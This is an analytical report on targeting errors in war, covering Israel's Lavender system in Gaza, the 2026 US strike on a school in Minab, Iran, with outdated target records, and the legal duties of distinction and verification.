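The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's announcement that it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war. That total covers every type of target. Even if each had been the home of a different man on the list, the army would have attacked the homes of fewer than half of the 37,000 men by then, and a 10% error rate would mean that 1,500 of those homes belonged to wrongly listed men. But a bomb aimed at one wrongly listed man could also kill his whole family, so such errors could cause more deaths than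 there were errors.

### A shared name

Some of the errors the officers mentioned were link errors, involving residents who had the same name and nickname as a militant. Many Arabic nicknames consist of "Abu", meaning "father of", and the name of a son, so many men can share one. Surnames may not help much to tell them apart. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each. Where a few such families make up much of a neighbourhood, a matching surname is weak evidence that two records describe the same man. A birth date or identity number would usually distinguish men who share a name.

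### Rescue workers and police

Such details would not have protected civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes made status errors by flagging these workers, as well as policemen and militants' relatives, because they communicated in similar ways to known militants.

According to Abraham, a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The software therefore learned to flag people like them. When the army lowered the threshold and defined a militant more broadly, B. said, the machine also began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

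A correct label can also become outdated. One source asked whether a man who had left Hamas still counted as a member. The officer called A. said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two" could be bombed. Under such a policy, the army could rely on an outdated record to kill a man who had left Hamas a year before the war.

### A borrowed phone, an empty house

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person at home. Another source said that people in wartime Gaza changed phones all the time, lost them or gave them to friends and wives.

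A militant's phone that passes to someone else can mislead the army in two ways. If the software attributes the militant's old calls to the new user, that person's score rises, which is a link error. If the army is looking for the militant himself, it may follow the phone to someone else's house, which is a location error. An officer who checked the target's sex by listening to a voice on the phone would notice that the militant's wife had it, but not that his brother did.

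Even when the intended target had the phone, he might leave before the bomb fell. One source recalled that tracking had placed a man at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were still inside, according to Abraham. Three officers said they had witnessed an attack on a family home where the target turned out to be absent.

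Human Rights Watch points out that phone location data cannot establish that a particular person is in a particular place. A position estimated from phone masts is imprecise, and in Gaza the war had damaged the network and cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones.

The army's estimate of how many other people were in a house had a similar weakness. The officers said software took the number of people registered there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten registered residents counted as holding five people. But a family usually leaves or stays together, and those who stay may take in relatives, so the house could have been empty or held thirty. One officer said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The data Human Rights Watch found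 in the website's code included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, but the organisation could not definitively confirm what the army used them for.

When the army did not know exactly where some targeted senior commanders were, it allegedly destroyed more buildings. B. recalled an attack in which the army brought down four buildings, knowing only that the target was in one of them.

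### Face recognition at checkpoints

Israel also identified people in Gaza by their faces. In November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers had ordered displaced Palestinians to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* summarises later investigations, which described permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras connected to a large database of photographs. Unit 8200 ran the programme and used tools such as Google Photos to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage.

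Whistleblowers said that the system wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that soldiers arrested and interrogated them as a result. The article, by the legal researcher Emelie Andersin, does not name these civilians or give their number, so the testimony shows that wrong matches happened but not how often.

Poor light, movement and awkward camera angles make such errors more likely. So does a long list of wanted people, because the software compares every face with every entry. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million and the list has 10,000 faces. A person who is not on the list then has about a 1% chance of matching someone who is. If 100,000 such people pass the checkpoint, the software will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

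These are link errors. A soldier who has stopped someone can still compare identity cards, fingerprints or a second photograph before the person comes to serious harm. This safeguard is lost if a false match goes straight into a targeting database. Andersin considers what would happen if Lavender received such matches, but does not establish that it did. Even a correct match would not be enough to justify an attack, since a camera can confirm a man's identity without showing whether he is a fighter.

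### New testimony in 2026

More Israeli soldiers have since spoken. In *NAZA*, an article about their documentary of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he heard families going about their lives and then cleared the strike on their home. The directors add that "in many cases" the intended target was not there, which supports the earlier accounts of location errors.

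The directors had already used some of the 24 interviews in articles for +972 and other outlets, so the six officers from 2024 may be among the 24. Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The Israeli critic Zehavi argues in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* (2026) that the directors misinterpreted the army's careful efforts to avoid killing civilians.

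B.'s claim that the army was under pressure to find targets also has separate support. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

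In January 2026, after long disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's figures, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of about 70,000. That figure covers the whole war and does not show how many people died because of an entry in Lavender. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, Human Rights Watch categorises Lavender as a system that classifies people by drawing inferences from data, and calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. An analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concludes that Lavender violates the law of war.

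The 10% figure still rests on the sample from October 2023. To improve on it, investigators would need to know which strikes began with a Lavender score, who died in them and what those people had been doing. The army may not have this information. After assassinations in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time, and that in those cases they did not know whether the bomb had killed the man on the list.

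## The school in Minab: an outdated target record

Target lists contain buildings as well as people, and entries for buildings can also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces at fault. The likely cause was outdated intelligence, according to two people cited in the Daily Herald.

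The attack at Minab targeted a building rather than a person, but a target entry identifies a building much as a name identifies a person. The attack appears to have hit the coordinates that planners chose. The building there was the one in the record, but it had been a school for about ten years. This was a status error, so a more accurate missile would not have prevented it.

### The morning of the strike

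*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, uses videos, satellite images and interviews to reconstruct the morning of the strike. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached the school, staff phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

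The provincial governor put the attack at about 10:45, but another father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first explosion threw him backwards (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Nobody outside the US military knows how many missiles or bombs struck the school.

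Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post thought it showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. President Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran was responsible, and months later told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars spent months identifying the victims and has named 157: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. Iran's count in November was 168 dead, 123 of them children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying Iran's state-run Press TV, but the number of children matches Airwars' list. In July, 25 US senators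 cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026).

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for the highest toll, 168 children and 14 teachers. This is probably a mix-up, because Iran's later total for everyone killed was 168, and Airwars has named 34 adults among the dead.

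### A naval building that became a school

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

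The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation and explains how the entry stayed wrong. The table combines this account with the satellite images that the Post and The New Arab describe.

| Date | At the site or in the records |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the future school and the naval base in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A new wall and a separate entrance divide the school from the base |
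| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in a tool that has no connection to the target database |
| Dates unknown | Analysts review the building several times, but nobody updates its entry |
| February 2026 | US forces strike the building, having reportedly relied on images about seven years old |

Old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. If the images were seven years old, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, the second entrance and the play area. Reviewers needed an older picture to compare them with. Albergotti (2026) similarly argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that someone who looked only at a current image, with a record describing a military site, would have had little reason to doubt the record.

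A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school in 2019, but that the discovery never became widely known among military and intelligence staff. The people who developed targets did not know about it.

According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of satellite images from different dates, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

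American targeting doctrine has a further, optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began the vetting. Making the step compulsory would have helped only if the vetters had checked sources outside the database, because its entry for the building was wrong.

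Some early accounts left open the possibility of a location error rather than an outdated record. One person told the Post that the building was on the approved list as a factory. Another said that a nearby arms depot was a target, and did not know whether planners had mistaken the school for it. If they had, the depot's entry would have been correct and needed no update. Later reports by AP and the Los Angeles Times make this less likely, because both describe a failure to update the military's information on the school building itself.

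### Warnings that the information was old

In July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The same sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the attack on the school.

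The account is anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed it, but it fits what officials told AP. The information that the building was a school was in a separate tool, and the warnings concerned only the age of the intelligence, so a commander could have seen every warning and still not have known that there were children in the building.

CNN's sources did not say how many targets carried such a warning, and the number matters a great deal in judging this decision. If 900 of the first 1,000 did, the warning on the school would hardly have stood out, though such a list would have been a poor basis for 1,000 strikes. If only 20 did, analysts could have re-checked them all in a few days.

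The New Arab, relaying CNN's report, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. The commanders could have removed unverified targets from the first day's list and returned to them later, since the building was a fixed target that had stood in the same place for more than ten years.

### What is known about AI's part

The US military used AI throughout the campaign. According to the Post, its Maven software supported nearly all of the American strikes by suggesting targets, supplying their coordinates and ranking them by importance. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a talk in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer explained that Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack each target. Anthropic's language model Claude searched and summarised documents within Maven. The Decoder reports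 that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

None of this establishes that AI proposed the school as a target. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades and that he would be surprised if this site was not already on a list. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile such lists. Hundreds of new locations were added to the list in the weeks before the war, but the Post could not determine whether the school was among them.

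"Suggested" could also mean either that Maven found a new target in satellite images or that it took an entry a person had written long before and moved it up the list. In the second case, AI would not have made the original mistake, but it could have made an attack based on that mistake more likely by producing a long, ranked list faster than analysts could check it. The history of the school's entry, including who or what first nominated it, would probably show which of these happened, if either did, but no such history is public.

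Critics of the campaign have separately alleged that the military relied too much on AI, as the Arms Control Association notes, and Bloomberg has reported that investigators found the same. The military could have relied too much on AI even if software did not pick the school. Staff may have treated Maven's list as already checked, or commanders may have cut the time for review because the software had made the other steps so fast. No one can tell what the finding means for this strike until it is published with its evidence.

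CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot. A person may well have made that decision in Minab, but human judgment offers little protection if it relies on a false description of the building.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters even found it in Iranian business listings. But the argument applies only to software set up to run such searches. A program that ranked targets from the military's database would have repeated the error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that the hardest part had always been supplying the system with current and accurate data.

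Similar disasters happened before the military put language models into its targeting software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces misidentified them.

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

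The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. An entry for the school could have stopped the attack even if the target database was wrong. Work on updating these lists was one of the tasks of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office drastically, and its work on the lists stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

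The evidence for a direct link is weaker than that. Bryant also said that when he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The school had opened years before the office existed, and nobody has shown that the office's staff were about to add the school to the list. The cuts did remove people whose job was to find such gaps, a year or less before a war in which the military attacked thousands of places. That may have removed the last chance to add the school, but it does not explain why the school was missing for so long.

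### An investigation that the Pentagon has not published

According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage review within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage, but one of the sources insisted that both could have been done at the same time.

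The general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

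By mid-October, unnamed sources were saying that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon did not publicly confirm this, and by early December 2026 it had still not published its findings. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, by contrast, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

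Secrecy inside the military may matter even more than the delay in telling the public. Cohen reports that CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Other entries as old as the school's may have stayed on the target list in the meantime.

Iran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik. Who is legally responsible for a strike on a mistaken target is a separate question, but a court case might reveal new facts, as Rahinah Ibrahim's did. However, the US government could try to withhold military records as state secrets.

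### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. Officers knew the agency's street address, but they estimated its position from house numbers on nearby streets and chose the wrong building. This location error went unnoticed partly because the databases that should have caught it contained a status error and still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China did not accept this explanation. At Minab, the target record apparently gave the right position but the wrong description. In both cities, the planners' records omitted a move that people living nearby could have told them about.

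### Would the proposed remedies have saved the school?

Linking the databases would have addressed the best-documented failure. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. The core of that system dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. With a working link, the 2019 note could have reached the school's entry almost seven years before the attack.

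Linking notes to target entries is a form of record linkage, however, and can go wrong in the same ways. A note about one building has to be attached to the entry for that building. If it is attached to the whole naval compound instead, a planner may read "part of the site is a school" and not know which part. Somebody must also have the duty to act on the note, because several reviews had already failed to change the entry, and a linked note that nobody opened would not have changed it either.

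Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public maps such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This check would not have depended on the analyst's note. It would probably have flagged the building, since the play area was visible on Google Earth and the school was in business listings.

Checking targets against a public map would also have flagged many others, because military bases often stand near schools, clinics and mosques. Suppose software checks 1,000 targets and flags the 150 that are within 100 metres of a protected site on the map. If five of those 150 are civilian buildings, about 3% of the flags reveal a mistaken target. At 20 minutes each, analysts could check all 150 in 50 hours, which is a small effort before a war. But tired reviewers who find nothing wrong with the first 40 may stop looking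 carefully. Flagging only the targets that have a school inside their outline would reduce the number, but could miss a school that the map shows 50 metres from its true position. An enemy could also add false schools to a public map, so analysts should look more closely at flagged targets rather than remove them from the list automatically.

The commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that intelligence was old, a kind of warning that applies to much of a list like this one. This check would warn them that a public map shows a school at one specific target's coordinates, and a commander would find it much harder to explain why he ignored that.

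Expiry dates would deal with records that nobody has checked for years. Suppose 1% of the sites on a list of 1,000 change use each year without anyone noticing. About 96 entries are now wrong if analysts last checked the list ten years ago, compared with about 20 if they checked it two years ago. The gain could be large, since American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

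An expiry date that only triggers a notice would add little to the warning that the Pentagon's platform reportedly already had. An expiry date would have protected the school only if the software kept expired entries off strike lists until someone renewed them, and if commanders could not easily override the block. Renewal would also have to require new evidence of what the building is used for. Otherwise an analyst could glance at the same images, confirm the naval base and renew the false entry for several more years.

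A strict rule of this kind takes a lot of work. If renewing an entry takes two hours, renewing 1,000 would take 50 analysts a working week. That seems feasible before a war that the United States had planned for decades, but it is harder once the fighting starts. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or roughly 460 a day. If all of them had been expired entries, renewing them at that pace would have taken about 115 analysts working eight hours a day on nothing else. Without those analysts, CENTCOM would have had to attack fewer places.

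## What distinction requires when the target is mistaken

The attack in Minab appears to have hit the building its planners had chosen, and that building was a school. Hitting the chosen target does not make an attack lawful. Distinction depends on whether the person or object attacked was a lawful target, so an attack on a person can turn out in four ways:

| | The person hit was a lawful target | The person hit was a civilian |
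|---|---|---|
| The attacker hit the intended person | A fighter with a correct file: no breach of distinction | A man whose file wrongly lists him as a fighter: possible breach |
| The attacker hit somebody else | Another fighter: normally no breach of distinction | A civilian mistaken for a fighter: possible breach |

For example, an army tracks an artillery commander's phone in order to kill him, but his younger brother, a private in the same unit, has borrowed it. The army kills the brother. It has made a location error, but it has killed a combatant whom it could lawfully have attacked anyway. In another case, the army finds and kills the man it is looking for, and his name, face and fingerprints all match. His file describes him as a courier because he often phones militants, but he is a journalist, so the army has killed a civilian.

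How often an army hits the intended person can therefore be a poor guide to how often it attacks civilians. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, 80 hit the intended person, but eight of those people were civilians whose files wrongly identified them as fighters. The other 20 strikes hit someone else, and 15 of those people were civilians. The army hit the intended person 80% of the time and attacked 23 civilians. Perfect identification would have reduced that to about ten, because a tenth of the files would still have been false. If the 20 stray strikes had all hit enemy soldiers instead, the total would have been eight.

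Fighters who have surrendered, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, have the same protection from attack as civilians. A different rule, proportionality, covers bystanders. It permits an attack that is expected to kill some civilians near a military target if the attacker takes precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

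### Whether a mistake breaches distinction

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who takes a civilian for a fighter breaches distinction. On a strict reading, the attacker does so whenever the target is in fact a civilian. Others hold that an honest and reasonable belief is enough to comply. On the narrowest reading, only an attacker who means to hit civilians, or recklessly ignores a serious risk of doing so, breaches the rule. The three readings give different results for an attacker who kills a civilian by mistake:

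| What the attacker did | Strict reading | Reasonable belief | Intent or recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Carelessly skipped an easy check | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Saw a serious risk and ignored it | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The wording of Article 51 favours the strict reading. Civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and the article makes no exception for mistakes. This reading appeals most to lawyers concerned with state responsibility, because a state can break many international obligations without being at fault. It also spares victims having to prove what an officer believed, when most of the evidence is in the attacker's files.

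The main objection is that a soldier could do everything right and still break the rule. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), states raised a similar objection when they negotiated Additional Protocol I. One ICRC draft required planners to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain called this an unrealistic absolute obligation, and states agreed instead on a duty to do everything feasible. That history is good evidence about Article 57, but weaker evidence about Article 51, which has no feasibility qualification.

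International judges have often asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed. In 2019, appeals judges applied this test to attacks on objects in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, cites an older precedent, the trial of German generals after the Second World War. One defendant, Lothar Rendulic, had laid waste to northern Norway in the mistaken belief that Soviet troops were pursuing him, and the judges acquitted him on that charge. Lawyers took from the case the rule that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

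An army controls much of what its officers know. An officer who opened the target database before the Minab strike could reasonably have believed the building was military, even though an analyst had recorded the school in a separate tool in 2019. That belief looks much less reasonable if it is judged against what the armed forces as a whole already knew.

Supporters of the narrowest reading point out that an attack has an "object" only because somebody aims it at something. Wood similarly argues that a breach must be traceable to a combatant's own choices. In his view, a commander who aims at an enemy headquarters is not targeting civilians, even if the commander knows that some will die. One objection is that this reading rewards officers for not finding out who is there. Counting recklessness as a breach reduces the problem, since an officer who deliberately avoids finding out has usually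 seen the risk.

Lawyers who disagree about a careless attack often disagree only about which rule the attacker broke, because a planner who skips an easy check breaches the verification duty on every reading. The choice of reading matters most when an attacker made every feasible check and still killed a civilian, because the victim's family can then claim a breach only on the strict reading.

### The American position

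The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so its statements about customary law are important. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Sari describes this as an "honest and genuine" belief, which speculation cannot support. An officer could sincerely hold such a belief after a careless review, but the manual separately requires feasible precautions.

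Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It also states that being a man of military age is not enough on its own to justify an attack. Kevin Jon Heller had already rejected that criterion in his work on drone strikes.

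The revision helps a person about whom the attacker knows little. It does less for a person or place with a false file, such as the school in Minab, because the file is itself information that indicates a military objective.

### Doubt and verification are separate duties

Article 57 covers what attackers must find out, while Articles 50 and 52 cover what they must assume if they are still in doubt. An attacker can comply with one duty and breach the other. An officer who trusts a target list completely may have no doubt, but breaches the verification duty by not opening a file that would take a minute to read. Another officer uses every available drone and informant and still cannot tell whether a man is a courier or a journalist. She has met the verification duty and must treat him as a civilian.

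Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information and legal judgment are about. Sari calls the last step individuation.

The earlier cases failed at different steps. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about the reliability of old intelligence before the Minab strike. In Gaza, officers bombed a house at 3 a.m. because a phone had been there at 8 p.m., without confirming that the target was still inside. The reported 20-second check of a Lavender target's voice could reveal that the person on the phone was a woman, but it provided almost no evidence that a man was a fighter.

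The duty to verify concerns the person actually attacked, so an attacker can breach it even if the person killed by mistake turns out to be a lawful target. The army that killed the artillery commander's brother had gathered evidence about the commander. If it could feasibly have checked who was carrying the phone and did not, it failed to verify its target, even though the brother was a combatant. The Norwegian military manual requires planners to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires attackers to confirm that they have the intended target.

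According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting someone on an approved list does not fulfil the duty, which continues until the attack. The Danish manual also calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. An analyst who checks a phone-based score against more records from the same phone does not meet that standard.

At the negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. The British manual now extends them to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. On that test, an analyst with the power to reject a software-generated target also has a duty to verify it.

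### Whether an error rate can be a legal threshold

States describe the certainty an attacker needs in different words, as Sari's comparison shows:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial |
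| United States | Honest and genuine good-faith belief, not speculation |

Only the Norwegian standard converts easily into a number, and the result is uncomfortable. If an army attacked 1,000 people who each had a 51% chance of being fighters, it would expect to attack 490 civilians. The ICRC's commentary sets a standard at the other extreme, which many lawyers consider unrealistic because some doubt nearly always remains in war.

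Even with an agreed percentage, a list's precision would not be a legal test, because precision is an average. A list that is 90% correct can include a man whom the analyst knows to be an ambulance driver, and the list's accuracy about other people does not give him a 90% chance of being a fighter. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the international appeals chamber likewise refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones they hit and required a case-by-case assessment.

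Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. On his view, which draws on work by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk of misidentification. The reasoning resembles Tepping's rule for linking records. If p is the chance that the target is a fighter, A the value of hitting a fighter and H the harm of hitting a civilian, an attack is worthwhile only when:

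p > H / (H + A)

If hitting a civilian does nine times as much harm as hitting an ordinary fighter does good, p, the probability that the target has been correctly identified, must exceed 90%. If hitting a commander does nine times as much good as hitting an ordinary fighter, the threshold for striking the commander drops to 50%.

Many officers probably think this way, which explains why they accept more uncertainty when an attack is urgent. But this reasoning gives a civilian mistaken for a general less protection than a civilian mistaken for a private. Article 50 makes no exception for important targets, and military advantage already counts when attackers weigh the harm to bystanders. Using that advantage again to excuse weak evidence about the target is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status.

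A high error rate can still show that evidence is inadequate, as in the earlier example where only 9% of the people flagged were targets. But a low error rate does not show that the evidence is adequate. An officer using a list that is 95% correct still has a duty to make any feasible check that might identify the other 5%.

### Two lists with the same error rate

The duty to verify targets can make two equally accurate lists differ legally. One army has a list of 1,000 buildings and another has a list of 1,000 men, and 100 entries on each are wrong. Comparing a building with a current map takes five minutes, so one analyst could check all the buildings in about 83 hours. If the check finds 80 of the 100 errors and removes no correct entries, 20 of the remaining 920 entries are wrong, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.2%.

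The men are on the second list because of their phone records. A drone must follow each man for two weeks to check him, so an army with 20 such drones would need almost two years to check all 1,000.

The army with the building list breaches the verification duty if it attacks without looking at the map. The army with the list of men does not breach that duty merely because it cannot follow 1,000 people at once. But it still has to deal with the remaining doubt, since being unable to check does not make the evidence stronger. It could follow 20 men for two weeks and attack only those it confirms as fighters. If it insists on attacking all 1,000 this week, its own timetable makes the checks impossible.

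"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. According to Sari, armies may consider the danger to their own troops and competing demands for surveillance aircraft. He also cites Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop the means to gather information in proportion to their resources. By that standard, a rich state could not easily excuse a target database that its analysts have no practical way to correct.

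The ICRC similarly argues that an attacker cannot choose an autonomous weapon too fast for anyone to stop and then claim that stopping it was not feasible. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use it. The same reasoning would apply to software that proposes targets faster than analysts can check them.

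### What makes a breach a war crime

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a breach of the law. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander of the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. When a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person in the attacker's position could have believed the victim was a combatant.

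Conviction is harder at the International Criminal Court, whose statute covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians and whose judges have held that recklessness does not satisfy the general requirement of intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact is a defence there if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. An officer who honestly but carelessly mistakes a school for a barracks would normally have that defence.

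In 2015, an American aircraft crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a nearby building that they thought the Taliban held. American investigators found in 2016 that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but they did not call the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

On the public evidence, the Minab attack would be similarly hard to prosecute. Nobody has shown that the analyst who identified the school in 2019 helped to plan the attack, or that the planners knew what the analyst had found. The reported warnings about old intelligence might support a charge of recklessness under the Galić standard, but much would depend on what they contained. A general notice covering hundreds of targets would be weak evidence. The case would be much stronger against a commander who approved the strike after seeing a play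 area in a recent image of the building.

### What a state owes for a mistake

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under a rule dating to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces. This matters when information is spread among several people, as it reportedly was before the Minab strike. Iran could argue that the United States had the information and failed to use it, without having to identify one American officer who knew everything.

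If the reports are correct, there is a strong case that the United States breached the customary duty to verify targets. The first precaution in the Pentagon's own manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target. Checking a map would have taken minutes, the building could not move, and Iran had not forced the Americans to attack it that morning. The United States could reply that its staff had thousands of targets to prepare and relied on the official record. That might excuse the individual planners, but it is a weaker defense for the state, which kept the record and chose when to begin the war.

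Whether it also breached distinction depends on which reading is correct. On the strict reading it did, because the building was a school. On the reasonable-belief reading, the answer depends on whether the 2019 note counts as information available to the planners. On the narrowest reading, the public evidence does not establish a breach.

An earlier case suggests how a tribunal might proceed. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs on a school and the streets around it, killing more than 50 people. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war, held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, although it did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians.

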